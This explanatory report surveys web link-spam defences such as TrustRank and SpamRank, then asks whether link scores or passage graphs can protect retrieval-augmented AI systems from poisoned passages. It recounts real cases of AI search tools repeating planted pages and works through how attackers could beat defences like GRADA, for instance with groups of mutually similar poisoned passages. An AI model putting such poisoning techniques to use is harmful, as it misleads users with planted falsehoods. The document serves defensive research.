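Here α is the damping factor, N is the number of pages on the web, and λ is the PageRank from "hijacked" links, which are links the spammer has obtained on other people's pages.

With α = 0.85, 1,000 supporting pages and no hijacked links, the target scores 460/N. If every page on the web has at least one outgoing link, the average page scores 1/N, so the target scores 460 times the average. Without links from the target back to the supporting pages, it would score only 128 times the average. Those links pass the target's score to the supporting pages, which send most of it back to the target.

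A hijacked link that carries ten times the average page's score raises the target page's score as much as 67 more supporting pages would.

Spammers can also gain by cooperating. Suppose two spammers each own a farm of 1,000 supporting pages. If the two targets link to each other and drop their links to the supporting pages, each target's score rises from 460/N to 851/N. The two farms' total PageRank stays the same, but less of it goes to the supporting pages.

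### TrustRank

TrustRank, by Gyöngyi and colleagues, follows links outward from trusted pages, because good pages seldom link to bad ones. It has three steps:

1. Rank all pages by inverse PageRank, which is PageRank computed with every link reversed. It is high for pages from which a surfer can reach many others.
2. Have an expert review the highest-ranked pages and keep the good ones as seeds.
3. Compute PageRank again, but let the surfer's random jumps land only on seeds. Each of the s seeds gets a fixed amount of (1 − α)/s, and all other pages get none.

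A page now has a score only if a chain of links leads to it from a seed. The damping factor reduces trust with every link in the chain, and each page divides its trust among the pages it links to. Gyöngyi and colleagues justify the division by arguing that people who put hundreds of links on a page choose each one less carefully.

In an example web of six pages, A, B and C are good, and X, Y and Z form a spam farm with X as its target. C links to X by mistake. Inverse PageRank ranks B and A highest, so an expert with time to review two pages picks those as seeds.

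| Page | Links to | PageRank | TrustRank | TrustRank without the mistaken link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (seed) | B | 0.105 | 0.248 | 0.404 |
| B (seed) | A, C | 0.114 | 0.286 | 0.418 |
| C | A, X | 0.073 | 0.122 | 0.178 |
| X (spam) | Y, Z | 0.356 | 0.186 | 0 |
| Y (spam) | X | 0.176 | 0.079 | 0 |
| Z (spam) | X | 0.176 | 0.079 | 0 |

Under PageRank, all three spam pages outrank all three good ones. TrustRank moves both seeds above the farm, but X still ranks above C. The mistaken link passes only 0.052 of trust to X, but the farm's internal links recirculate this trust and multiply it by 3.6, just as they multiply ordinary PageRank. Without the mistake, the farm would have no trust. Half of C's links go to spam in this example, which would be unusual for a good page on the real web, so a single mistake there normally does less damage.

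### The AltaVista test

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on the August 2003 index of the search engine AltaVista, with its pages grouped into 31,003,946 sites. They took the 25,000 sites with the highest inverse PageRank as candidate seeds. Some of these were spam copies of web directories, so they dropped every site that no major directory listed, which left about 7,900. Gyöngyi reviewed the top 1,250 and accepted only 178 as seeds. Each seed had to be free of spam. It also had to be run by an identifiable organization, such as a university, a government agency or a company, because such sites seemed less likely to deteriorate.

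The team measured the results on the 748 hand-judged sites described earlier. Under PageRank, almost a fifth of the judged sites in the second of the 20 groups were spam. When the team ranked all sites by TrustRank instead and split them into groups of the same sizes, the top five groups contained virtually no spam. Spam sites from the second PageRank group fell seven groups on average, while most reputable sites stayed where they were.

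TrustRank was less useful further down its ranking. In its eleventh group, 31% of the judged sites were spam. The top ten groups together were 86% good, not much better than the 82% in the whole sample, and they held only 55% of the good sites. A high score was therefore strong evidence that a site was good, but a middling score was little help in telling good sites from spam.

More than 13 million sites had no incoming links, so their trust score was zero whether they were spam or not. Gyöngyi and colleagues did not consider this serious, because such sites also have the lowest possible PageRank and seldom appear near the top of search results. A bigger worry is that Gyöngyi judged both the seed sites and the test sites. He had learned how by watching a search company's experts, who could not spare the weeks the task required.

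### Methods that start from suspicion

Low trust may only mean that a page is obscure. A page with high PageRank and little trust is more suspicious, since its importance must come from somewhere other than the trusted sites. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe a measure of this called relative spam mass:

spam mass = (p − p̃)/p

Here p is the page's ordinary PageRank, and p̃ is its score when only known good pages receive the fixed amount. In the six-page example, with A and B as the known good pages, X's score falls from 0.356 to 0.062, so its spam mass is 83%. A's spam mass is 21%. C's is 45%, even though C is not spam, because C is not one of the known good pages and so receives no fixed amount.

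On the AltaVista data, this method flagged 25,000 sites, and about 95% of them were the targets of large farms. The flagged sites were fewer than one in a thousand, so the method picked out only extreme cases. When Castillo and colleagues tried to classify every host (roughly, every website) by a similar ratio of TrustRank to PageRank, they mislabeled about 25% of honest hosts as spam. Spam mass also misses a target that gets most of its score through hijacked links, because that score comes from good pages.

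Other methods look for the link patterns that farms create. Fetterly, Manasse and Najork counted how many pages had each exact number of links. Some numbers were far more common than the overall pattern predicted, and most pages with those numbers belonged to large, machine-made farms. A spammer can avoid this check by varying the number of links from page to page. Zhang and colleagues instead looked for groups of pages that multiply the PageRank they receive from outside. With the damping factor α at 0.85, a group can multiply it by at most about 6.7, and the linked targets of cooperating farms come close to that limit. Groups of bloggers who often link to each other also come close, so a high factor doesn't prove spam.

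SpamRank, which Benczúr, Csalogány, Sarlós and Uher present in the AIRWeb volume, needs no human review. It examines a page's supporters, the pages that contribute most to its PageRank. A program finds them by simulating about 1,000 surfers from every page, each stopping after a random number of clicks. If surfers who start at one page often stop at another, the first page supports the second.

The program then groups each page's supporters into bands by their own PageRank. Benczúr and colleagues expected an honest page's supporters to resemble the web as a whole, with a few high scores, more middling ones and a great many low ones. For instance, 10 supporters might fall in the highest band, 40 in the next, 160 in the one below and 640 in the lowest. The logarithms of these counts lie on a straight line. The pages of a farm tend to have similar scores, so they fall mostly in one or two bands.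 If the correlation with a straight line is below 0.85, the program penalises all the supporters. Finally, it spreads suspicion the way TrustRank spreads trust, by computing PageRank with random jumps that favour the penalised pages. The pages they boost then receive high suspicion scores.

Benczúr and colleagues tested SpamRank on 31.2 million German pages from April 2004. They drew 100 pages from the five groups with the highest SpamRank and found plenty of spam, but more than half of the pages were honest. Most of the honest pages came from forums, shop catalogues and document archives, where software generates thousands of pages with the same pattern of links. The researchers consider it fair to mark these pages because their PageRank is inflated too. That argument works if a search engine uses the marks only to correct its ranking, but deleting the pages would remove a lot of legitimate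 material.

People had trouble with the same distinction. When three of the researchers judged the same 100 pages, their agreement was poor, with a kappa of 0.45 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers also admit that a spammer could build a farm whose supporters have the expected mix of scores. Even so, *Robust PageRank and Locally Computable Spam Detection Features*, by Andersen, Borgs and colleagues, describes measures based on supporters as particularly successful.

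Becchetti, Castillo and colleagues explain in *Web Spam Detection* that a page in a link farm has many supporters one or two links away, but fewer than expected at greater distances. Their Truncated PageRank ignores the nearest levels of links, so many spam pages lose much of their score. A classifier that combined it with ordinary PageRank and link counts found 77% to 78% of the spam hosts in a British collection from 2002, with a false positive rate of 1.6% to 2.5%.

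### Learning from a host's neighbours

*Know your Neighbors*, by Castillo and colleagues, combined evidence from links and text on the British crawl of 2006, which covered 77.9 million pages on about 11,400 hosts. For each host they computed 140 link features and 96 text features. The link features included TrustRank, Truncated PageRank and how quickly the number of supporters grows with distance. They classified the hosts with bagged decision trees.

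| Evidence | Spam hosts found | Honest hosts flagged | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 64.9% | 3.7% | 0.683 |
| Links only | 79.4% | 9.0% | 0.659 |
| Text and links | 78.7% | 5.7% | 0.723 |
| Text, links and neighbours' scores | 85.2% | 6.1% | 0.750 |
| The same, repeated once | 88.4% | 6.3% | 0.763 |

Detectors found more spam using links than using text, but they also raised more false alarms. Adding text to the link features removed over a third of the false alarms and hardly reduced the spam found. Becchetti and colleagues give a reason the two complement each other. A spammer can get past text checks with little effort by copying a whole honest site and changing a few links. Rebuilding a link farm across many domains probably takes more effort, but some farms have the same link statistics as honest sites, and detectors can find those only from their text.

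The last two rows of the table are based on whether a host's neighbours are spam. Castillo and colleagues first checked which hosts link to which, counting only those with known labels. Almost all honest hosts linked mostly to honest hosts, while spam hosts linked to both kinds. Incoming links separated spam from honest hosts much better. For more than 85% of spam hosts, over 70% of the hosts linking to them were spam. For more than 75% of honest hosts, under 20% of the hosts linking to them were spam.

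This pattern can help correct a classifier's predictions. A host might get a spam score of 0.4, just too low to flag, while the hosts linked with it average 0.9. Castillo and colleagues added the average score of each host's neighbours as a feature and retrained the classifier, a method called stacked graphical learning. They then repeated the process with the improved scores. Because the method uses predicted scores for the neighbours, it also works when nobody has labelled them.

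They tried two other ways of smoothing the labels. One split the hosts into 1,000 tightly linked clusters and gave all hosts in a cluster the same label if their average score was high or low enough. The other spread the scores along links with a random walk. Neither improved the bagged classifier much. The best F-measure was 0.728 with clustering and 0.733 with the random walk.

Even the best result, an F-measure of 0.763 with 88.4% of the spam found, implies that about a third of the flagged hosts were honest. A search engine could reduce false alarms by accepting a lower detection rate. The link features, like the text features, had also become less accurate over time. Essentially the same link-based classifier had reached an F-measure of 0.879 on the 2002 collection, compared with 0.659 in 2006.

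### Why links carried information

The methods that spread trust or labels along links work because reputable pages seldom link to spam and a spammer cannot edit most pages.

Owners of good pages usually have no reason to send their readers to spam, so a link from a good page, such as a university's, reflects somebody's judgement of the page it points to. If these owners linked at random, a search engine could learn nothing about a page from their links.

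A spammer can link from his own pages to any university he likes, and many spammers did. TrustRank therefore passes trust only in the direction of the link, so a page gains nothing by linking to a trusted seed page. To gain trust, the spammer needs a link on a page that belongs to someone else. This works because he cannot edit every page. If he could, he would add his link to the seed pages, and reputable pages would routinely link to spam.

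Links can also mislead even when spammers cannot edit good pages. The owner of a good page may link to a spammer's honey pot because its documentation is useful, or may sell the spammer a link as advertising. Both kinds of link pass trust to the spammer.

SpamRank and the other methods that look for link farms depend less on the first fact, because they search for signs that one person made many links. They still depend on the second, because a spammer who could place links on any page he chose could get links from pages of every rank, as an honest site does, and would not need a farm.

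### Limits known at the time

TrustRank cannot distinguish good pages from bad ones when no chain of links leads to them from a seed page. In *Topical TrustRank*, Wu, Goel and Davison used about 194,000 seed pages from the Open Directory on a January 2001 crawl of 65 million pages. About 80% of the crawled pages could not be reached from any seed.

TrustRank also favours subjects with more seeds. A page's score is the average of the scores it would get from each topic's seeds alone, weighted by the number of seeds. If 900 seeds concern sport and 100 concern image processing, sport counts nine times as much. A spam page that tricks one sports site into linking to it may then outrank honest pages about image processing. Popular subjects tend to have the most seeds, and spammers are especially interested in them.

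Wu and colleagues computed a trust score for each topic and added the scores with equal weight. They tested this on about 350,000 Swiss sites, including 3,589 known spam sites. The top ten of 20 ranked groups of sites contained 90 of the spam sites under PageRank, 58 under TrustRank and 42 under the topical version. Further refinements, including finer topics, reduced the number to 33. However, equal weights also raise the scores of spam that has got into a small topic.

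On these data, ordinary TrustRank removed only about a third of the spam from the top ten groups, probably partly because of the seeds. Wu and colleagues had taken 20,005 seed sites from a directory, too many to check by hand, and the directory listed 95 known spam sites. Gyöngyi's 178 seeds were much cleaner but had taken far more work per site. It would have been expensive for a search engine to review enough sites for wide coverage with the same care.

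A spammer who buys an expired domain inherits its trust as well as its PageRank, and if the domain was a seed, it receives trust directly with every random jump. Gyöngyi and colleagues chose seed sites run by established institutions partly to reduce this risk, but they could not require the same of every site the seeds linked to.

Mishne, Carmel and Lempel point out in the AIRWeb volume that a site can have both honest and spam links pointing to it, as many online shops do, so labelling whole sites is too crude. They proposed judging each link in a blog comment by comparing the words of the post, the comment and the linked page. If a comment under a post about gardening linked to a casino, the search engine could ignore that link and still count the others on the page. But a spammer who wrote a comment about gardening and linked to a page that sold seeds could pass the check.

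## Do links between websites still help when their text is embedded?

An embedding represents only a passage's words, so methods such as TrustRank have no links to follow in an index of embedded passages. But an operator can store each passage's web address, look up a score for how well linked the site is, and use that score in ranking. An attacker with a new website then needs good links as well as the right wording.

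### Adding a site's score to the ranking

Raw PageRank scores vary too widely to combine with similarity scores, so the operator converts them to a narrower scale, for example by taking logarithms. The system retrieves a pool of candidates by similarity, then reorders them by multiplying each similarity by the site's score, adding the two with fixed weights, or using the site's score only to break near-ties.

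Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin. The combination can cause bleeding, but an attacker has set up a new website that calls it harmless. The pool holds four passages:

| Passage | Similarity | Site score | Product | Sum weighted 0.4 and 0.6 | Sum weighted 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned passage, new website | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.840 |
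| Correct answer, pharmacist's blog | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.824 |
| Correct answer, national health service | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.846 |
| Clinic opening hours, city council | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.540 |

The weights apply to similarity and site score, in that order. Ranking by similarity alone puts the poisoned passage first. All three formulas put the health service first, but the product and the first sum also rank the useless page of opening hours above the pharmacist's correct answer. The last sum avoids this mistake, though the health service leads by only 0.006. If the attacker raised the poisoned passage's similarity to 0.91, it would rank first again.

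A system might use the site score to break ties among passages within 0.10 of the highest similarity. The health service would rank first here too. But if the attacker copied the question into his passage and reached a similarity of 0.97, both correct answers would fall outside the margin.

Multiplying a passage's similarity by its website's link score is harder for an attacker to beat. Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so if the link score is 0.30, no wording can raise the passage's final score above 0.30. This limit doesn't hold for a plain dot product, which has no fixed maximum.

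Moving the poisoned passage out of first place may not keep it out of a language model's input, however. The pool in this example has only four passages, so a model given the top five results would still receive the poisoned one.

### Can language models judge a site's standing?

In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) tested whether language models already know which websites are well established. They labelled 10,000 web domains from 0 to 9 by PageRank and asked five open models to rank lists of ten domains, one from each level. The best result came from Qwen3-32B, whose ranking had a correlation of 0.75 with the PageRank order (1 would be a perfect match) when it saw only the domain names. When it also saw text from each site, the correlation fell to 0.70. Yao and colleagues suggest that the extra text draws a model's attention to style and fluency, which an attacker can control.

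They then tested whether this knowledge improves answers. They wrote 120 yes-or-no questions on medicine, science and current affairs, and collected ten web pages for each through Bing, deliberately mixing sites with high and low PageRank. In the authority filter, a model rated the ten web addresses without seeing the question or the pages' text, and only the best-rated pages went into the final prompt. Two other filters rated the pages by relevance or by usefulness for answering. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when each filter kept three pages:

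| Model | No filter | Relevance | Usefulness | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3 | 51.7 | 58.3 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.3 | 45.0 | 66.7 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.0 | 58.3 | 63.3 | 68.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.8 | 41.7 | 52.5 | 64.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 55.0 | 48.3 | 71.8 |

The authority filter raised accuracy by 13 to 17 percentage points. Filtering by relevance lowered it for four of the five models, which fits the earlier finding that a false passage can be highly relevant.

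These results show that a site's reputation can help, but not that links do, because the filter used the model's rating of the address instead of PageRank. The two can differ a lot. Qwen3-32B gave a 9 to the education department of Xinjiang, a Chinese region, although the site's PageRank label was only 2. The model was probably right, since only government bodies can register such an address. But it also gave a 6 to Tieba, a forum where anyone can post, whose label was 0. An attacker might be able to exploit these ratings by registering a name that sounds official. Yao and colleagues did not test that, and a name alone would not raise a site's PageRank.

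The questions also suited the method, because Yao and colleagues chose subjects on which low-authority sites may give plausible but wrong answers. The pages were ordinary web pages, not ones planted by an attacker who could choose where to publish.

### Scores assigned by hand

In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) tested multiplying each document's score by a score for its source. Their corpus had 120 health documents, including ten they had written to mislead. They set the source scores themselves: 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for users' posts and 0.30 for AI-generated text. Every planted document was labelled as a user's post or AI-generated text, so its score fell by 60% or 70%.

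Even with this advantage, the method removed few planted documents. Across ten queries, planted documents took 16 of the 50 places in the top five results under ordinary ranking and 14 after reranking. Their number fell for four queries, stayed the same for four and rose for two. However, reranking raised the share of relevant documents in the top five from 48% to 72%.

A planted post that stays in the top five probably does so because the pool of 15 candidates contained few documents from strong sources. A post with a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.32 after multiplication, and a government page needs a similarity of only 0.36 to beat it. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon acknowledge that their design made some success likely. They add that an attacker who gave his documents a false source label would escape the penalty.

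*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to ReliabilityRAG, scores single claims instead of documents. A language model breaks each document into short statements, such as "Donald Duck, creation year, 1934". The system ranks each statement by 0.4 times its relevance plus 0.6 times its credibility, then links the best ones into a chain of reasoning.

Jiang and colleagues gave every Wikipedia document a credibility score of 10 and every planted document a 1 in what they call the ideal setting. This gave the defence the answer to the hardest part of its task, identifying the planted documents. In a more realistic setting, a language model assigned the scores by judging whether the claims seemed true. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one, with Llama 3 8B and one planted document per question. All three test sets require facts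 from several documents.

| Test set | Scores assigned by hand | Scores from a model | No scoring step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 53.4 | 40.3 | 37.8 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 45.4 | 29.9 | 30.1 |
| MuSiQue | 29.1 | 19.5 | 17.2 |

The hand-assigned scores added 12 to 16 percentage points. The model's scores added about two points on two of the three sets and nothing on the third, so the credibility scores were useful mainly when somebody already knew which documents were false. The rest of the system still helped, since ordinary RAG answered only 19.3% of the HotpotQA questions correctly with the planted document present.

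Neither defence used links. A link-based score would not need hand-assigned labels, but it would work only if attackers had to publish on poorly linked sites.

### Planted pages that AI search tools repeated

Published cases show which sites attackers have used. The companies behind AI search tools don't disclose exactly how those tools rank pages, so whether a link-based score would have stopped a given page is a matter of judgement.

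In 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested the easiest route by publishing an article on his own little-visited website. He describes the test in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*. He ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, put himself first, and cited an invented contest in South Dakota. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to people who asked about it.

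Reordering pages by score would not have helped, because no other page covered the subject and this one would have ranked first even with a low score. A minimum score for inclusion would probably have kept the page out, but it would also have excluded most personal websites.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later published a rival article in which she put herself first, but the chatbot still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because his BBC report and a few blog posts had repeated his claim, although the BBC report said it was false. If he is right, mentions on other sites mattered once two pages competed, but this is his guess about one case. Gizmodo reports that both Google and ChatGPT stopped repeating the claim after the publicity.

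#### Open platforms

An attacker can avoid a new site's low score by posting on an established one. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* recounts how Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eyelid disease called bixonimania in early 2024. The team put two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server, which hosts research before peer review. At least one of the papers stated that it was entirely made up. By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT were describing the disease as real.

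The name was new, so no genuine pages about bixonimania competed with the hoax. But some of the false answers were responses to questions about eyelid discolouration and blue light, which other pages presumably covered. Scoring whole sites by their links would have helped the hoax, because Medium and preprint servers have many good links. Scoring each page would have worked better at first, since a new post has few links of its own. But some scientists later cited the papers, which would have weakened that signal too. The chatbots may also have learned the claim in training, in which case no ranking of search results would have stopped them from repeating it.

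#### A network that earned real links

The Pravda network is a Russia-aligned group of about 90 websites that has published about 6 million articles, mostly copied from pro-Russia channels on the messaging service Telegram. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that ChatGPT and Gemini used the network's content in answers. Wikipedia articles and X's Community Notes, which users add to posts, also cited the network.

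The 90 sites would have no TrustRank if their only incoming links came from one another. But ISD's *Link by link* (2025) found pages on 919 outside sites that linked to the network between July 2024 and July 2025. ISD reviewed one page from each of the 303 English-language sites. Of these pages, 81% treated the Pravda article they linked to as credible, and only 3% explained that it came from an information operation. The sites that treated an article as credible included The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes. TrustRank would pass trust along such links, even from a page that refuted the article, because it ignores the text around a link.

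How often chatbots repeat the Pravda network's claims is disputed. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported a rate of 33% in March 2025. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* tested four chatbots on 13 questions the following month and found that 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim and 8% (34 answers) cited a Pravda site. Only four of those 34 answers used the site to support the false claim.

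The difference may come from the questions. Of the 34 answers with Pravda citations, 14 came from NewsGuard's highly specific prompts and 20 from prompts written to match obscure Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. The researchers attribute the citations to data voids, topics on which few reliable pages exist. A site score could help better-established pages outrank the network on a widely covered topic, but on an obscure one there would be few reliable pages to promote, and the network's own links might be good enough to meet a minimum score.

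#### Expired and hacked sites

In 2025 James Brockbank, who runs the marketing agency Digitaloft, asked ChatGPT to recommend online casinos. Among its sources he found many lists on expired domains that somebody had bought and reused. TechRadar reports that some of the domains had belonged to charities. Another source was a page about online slot machines on the apparently hacked website of an American summer camp. That page used white text on a white background, so comparing its visible and extracted text would have exposed it.

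Brockbank does not know who made the pages or whether they were aimed at ChatGPT. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Recommendations Potentially Influenced By Hacked Sites* points out that he was reporting personal tests, not a full study. But online casinos are not an obscure topic, so a lack of other pages cannot explain these results. A link-based score could have made the results worse, since an expired charity domain still has the links the charity earned.

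Scammers have used the same method for fake customer support. In December 2025 the security company Aurascape reported that attackers had planted false airline phone numbers on hacked government and university sites, on WordPress blogs, and on YouTube and Yelp. When its researchers asked Perplexity for the official Emirates reservations number, it gave them the number of a scam call centre. According to Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning*, Google's AI Overview also gave false numbers for Emirates and cited ten sources, some of which appeared to be government and university websites.

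Emirates can publish its own number, so the topic was not a data void. A general score would still have favoured the planted pages on government and university sites over many honest travel sites. For this kind of question, it would be better to prefer the airline's own website, whatever its PageRank. Graphika found a related scheme that placed false support guides for banks and payment services on 14 websites that hackers had probably taken over. The scammers used local government and university pages because search engines rate such domains highly.

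Operators can fix some of these failures. They can reset a site's score when its domain changes owners, if they learn of the change. They can also compare each page's subject with the rest of its site, which could flag slot machine reviews on a summer camp's website. This check would be less useful on a university's website, where legitimate pages cover almost every subject.

### Private collections

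A company's document store usually has no web links to score. Some internal wikis have links between pages, but any employee who can edit the wiki can add a link. An attacker who takes over an employee's account may be able to edit hundreds of pages.

The closest substitute for links is a record of who added or changed each document. A company knows who its users are, which a search engine usually does not. It could give a high score to a safety manual approved by two managers and a low score to a file a contractor uploaded yesterday. This score would fill PageRank's role in the ranking formula, but it would depend on access controls instead of other people's opinions.

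If a planted file enters through an account with a high score, the score helps the attacker, as it did on the hacked university sites. Old files often have no clear owner, and a company may import documents from suppliers or customers whose checks it cannot see. Source labels must also come from the system's own records, because Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's warning about false labels applies to any field that the uploader can fill in.

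### When an obscure source is right

PageRank measures how well connected a site is, which doesn't always match how accurate its claims are. Yao and colleagues list several kinds of honest sources that PageRank underrates. A respected academic blog may score lower than a news aggregator but have more expertise in its subject. A local government site may have few incoming links but be the final authority on local rules. New sources also score low until other sites find and link to them.

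These errors can reverse a correct ranking. Suppose a small clinic is the first to report a contaminated batch of a drug. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon give unknown sources a score of 0.35, lower than a blog's. With a similarity of 0.90, the clinic's warning would score 0.315. An older government page describing the drug as safe would score 0.54 with a similarity of only 0.60, so the formula would rank the outdated page above the warning.

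Raising the minimum link score would remove spam, but also honest sites that have no incoming links. It would also remove pages on obscure topics where honest information is already scarce, leaving a well-linked operation such as the Pravda network with less competition.

An operator can limit the harm by giving the site score a small weight, as in the last column of the warfarin example, but the attacker then needs only a slightly higher similarity to make up for a low site score. The operator can also keep the low-scoring page and tell the user where its claim comes from. In Germain's case, Google and ChatGPT could have shown users that the hot-dog ranking came from the personal website of the man it placed first.

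## Can a graph of the passages themselves replace the link graph?

Embedded passages have no links, but a program can build a graph by comparing their texts. An edge may mean that two passages resemble each other, or that one supports or contradicts the other. An algorithm such as PageRank can then run on this graph. The method needs no web addresses, so it also works in a company's document store. Most defences of this kind run after retrieval, on the ten or so passages closest to the user's question.

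### PageRank on similar passages

In *GRADA*, Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025) use PageRank almost unchanged. They noticed that PoisonedRAG's passages closely resemble the question but not the honest passages retrieved with them. The average similarity was about 0.82 among honest passages and about 0.35 between poisoned and honest ones. A passage that matches the question but none of the other results is therefore suspicious.

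GRADA retrieves ten passages where an ordinary system would retrieve five. It joins similar passages with weighted edges and computes a score for each passage i:

s(i) = (1 − d)/n + d × Σ s(j) × w(i, j)/W(j)

Here n is the number of passages, d is the damping factor (0.85), w(i, j) is the weight of the edge between i and j, and W(j) is the total weight of j's edges. Unlike a web page under PageRank, a passage gives more of its score to the passages it resembles most. The language model then reads the five passages with the highest scores.

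Zheng and colleagues tried three kinds of edge weight. One is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. Another is BM25, with one passage acting as the query and the other as the document. BM25 gives a different result when the two swap roles, so GRADA averages both. The last kind starts from the BM25 similarity and subtracts a penalty for closeness to the question q:

w(i, j) = max(sim(i, j) − α × [sim(i, q) + sim(j, q)], 0)

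The penalty's strength α is 0.4. Suppose similarities run from 0 to 1, honest passages have a similarity of 0.7 to the question, and a poisoned passage has 0.95. For two honest passages, the penalty is 0.4 × (0.7 + 0.7) = 0.56, so if their similarity to each other is 0.82, they keep an edge of 0.82 − 0.56 = 0.26. For the poisoned passage and an honest one, the penalty is 0.4 × (0.95 + 0.7) = 0.66. This exceeds their similarity of 0.35, so the edge disappears.

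The table shows how often GPT-3.5 gave the attacker's answer when each question had one poisoned passage:

| Edge weights | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 55.7% | 59.0% | 46.5% |
| Cosine | 26.1% | 48.6% | 29.0% |
| BM25 | 13.5% | 45.0% | 16.5% |
| BM25 with penalty | 3.0% | 10.0% | 8.5% |

Two ordinary rerankers, which score passages only on how well they fit the question, hardly helped. The better one lowered the attack's success rate to 46.5% on Natural Questions.

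Without any attack, the penalty lowered the share of exactly correct answers on HotpotQA from 64.3% to 50.0%, while the share rose slightly on Natural Questions and barely changed on MS MARCO. One HotpotQA question asks whether two New York buildings, Random House Tower and 888 7th Avenue, are both used for real estate. The passages about the two buildings may share few words, so a legitimate passage needed for the answer can look as isolated as a poisoned one.

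### A spam farm of five passages

GRADA's main tests use one poisoned passage per question. A small calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows why the number matters.

In an example with ten passages, nine are honest and equally similar to one another, and the tenth is poisoned and has no edges. The poisoned passage gets only the fixed amount, 0.15/10 = 0.015. Each honest passage distributes 85% of its score among the other eight and receives the same amount from them, so its score x satisfies x = 0.015 + 0.85x. This gives x = 0.1 for each honest passage, so the poisoned passage ranks last.

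Now suppose five of the ten are poisoned and resemble only one another. The same equation applies to them, so they average 0.1, the same as the honest passages. This holds even if they resemble one another only weakly, because the formula divides each edge by the passage's total edge weight. Even a group of two would average 0.1.

As in a spam farm on the web, a closed group of passages can multiply the fixed amount by up to about 6.7. But five passages make up half of this graph, while a farm of 1,000 pages was a tiny part of the web in 2005.

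In practice, poisoned passages also somewhat resemble honest ones. With the similarities that Zheng and colleagues measured, a single poisoned passage would score 0.056 and the nine honest ones 0.105 each. If five poisoned passages had a similarity of 0.95 to one another, they would score 0.104 each and the five honest ones 0.096, so the language model would read only poisoned passages.

An attacker could also copy the structure of the best spam farm by writing one central passage that covers four subtopics and four passages that each cover one of them. If these four resembled only the central passage, the central passage would score 0.24, far above any legitimate passage, but the other four would each drop to 0.066.

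Zheng and colleagues planted only one passage because, with PoisonedRAG's usual five, the system retrieved only poisoned text and the attack always succeeded. They argue that a clustering step could merge such repetitive passages into one before reranking. Retrieving twice as many passages as needed is also meant to keep the poisoned ones from forming a majority. However, an attacker can plant ten passages instead of five and word them differently enough to avoid merging.

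An extra test in the same paper raised the share of poisoned passages. When half of the retrieved passages were poisoned, cosine edges gave little more protection than no defence. The version with the penalty still lowered the attack's success by 27%, but it kept only 38% of the poisoned passages out of the model's input, while choosing five of the ten passages at random would have kept out half on average. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes poisoned passages are a minority.

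### Treating close agreement as suspicious

Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) draw the opposite conclusion in *TrustRAG*, where they take similarity between passages as a sign of an attack. An attacker who asks a language model for five versions of one lie gets five similar texts. TrustRAG therefore uses K-means clustering to split the retrieved passages into two groups by their embeddings, and treats a group as malicious if its embeddings are very close together.

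This filter should keep a group that mixes one poisoned passage with honest ones, since deleting the group would remove good evidence. TrustRAG checks for such groups with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order. Pairs of poisoned passages score higher than mixed pairs.

A single poisoned passage gets through the filter by design, and a later stage has to deal with it. There, the language model writes down what it already knows about the question, compares this with the remaining passages and discards those that conflict. With one PoisonedRAG passage per question and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, the attack succeeded as follows:

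| Defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 68% | 43% |
| Clustering only | 40% | 54% | 44% |
| Clustering and the model's own knowledge | 11% | 13% | 12% |

Most of the protection came from the model's memory. This Mistral model could answer 57% to 70% of these questions without any passages. It could not answer questions about last week's news or a company's internal rules from memory.

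GRADA therefore works against one poisoned passage but can fail against five, while TrustRAG's clustering can catch a group of five but not a lone passage. The clustering may also flag honest text, because passages from five newspapers that print the same news agency report form a tight group. *GuardRAG* (2026) describes a similar defence and reports both weaknesses: a few poisoned passages may leave no clear pattern, and the method may delete honest passages that agree closely.

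### Keeping the largest consistent set

Two passages can be almost identical and still disagree about the one name that matters. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, therefore build their graph from contradictions between answers. The method has four steps:

1. The language model answers the question once for each retrieved passage, seeing only that passage. In the tests, the method dropped any passage that led to "I don't know".
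2. A second model, trained to judge whether one statement contradicts another, compares every pair of answers. If it puts the probability of a contradiction at 0.5 or more, the two passages get an edge.
3. A program finds the largest set of passages with no edges between them, known as a maximum independent set. If several sets are equally large, it takes the one with the higher-ranked passages.
4. The language model answers the question again from that set.

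Suppose passages 1, 3 and 5 lead to the answer that Freddie Mercury wrote "Bohemian Rhapsody", and passages 2 and 4 lead to Elton John. The largest consistent set is 1, 3 and 5. If passage 5 is irrelevant and drops out, the two sets are tied, and the one with passage 1 wins because that passage ranks first. If the attacker's passage had ranked first, the Elton John set would have won.

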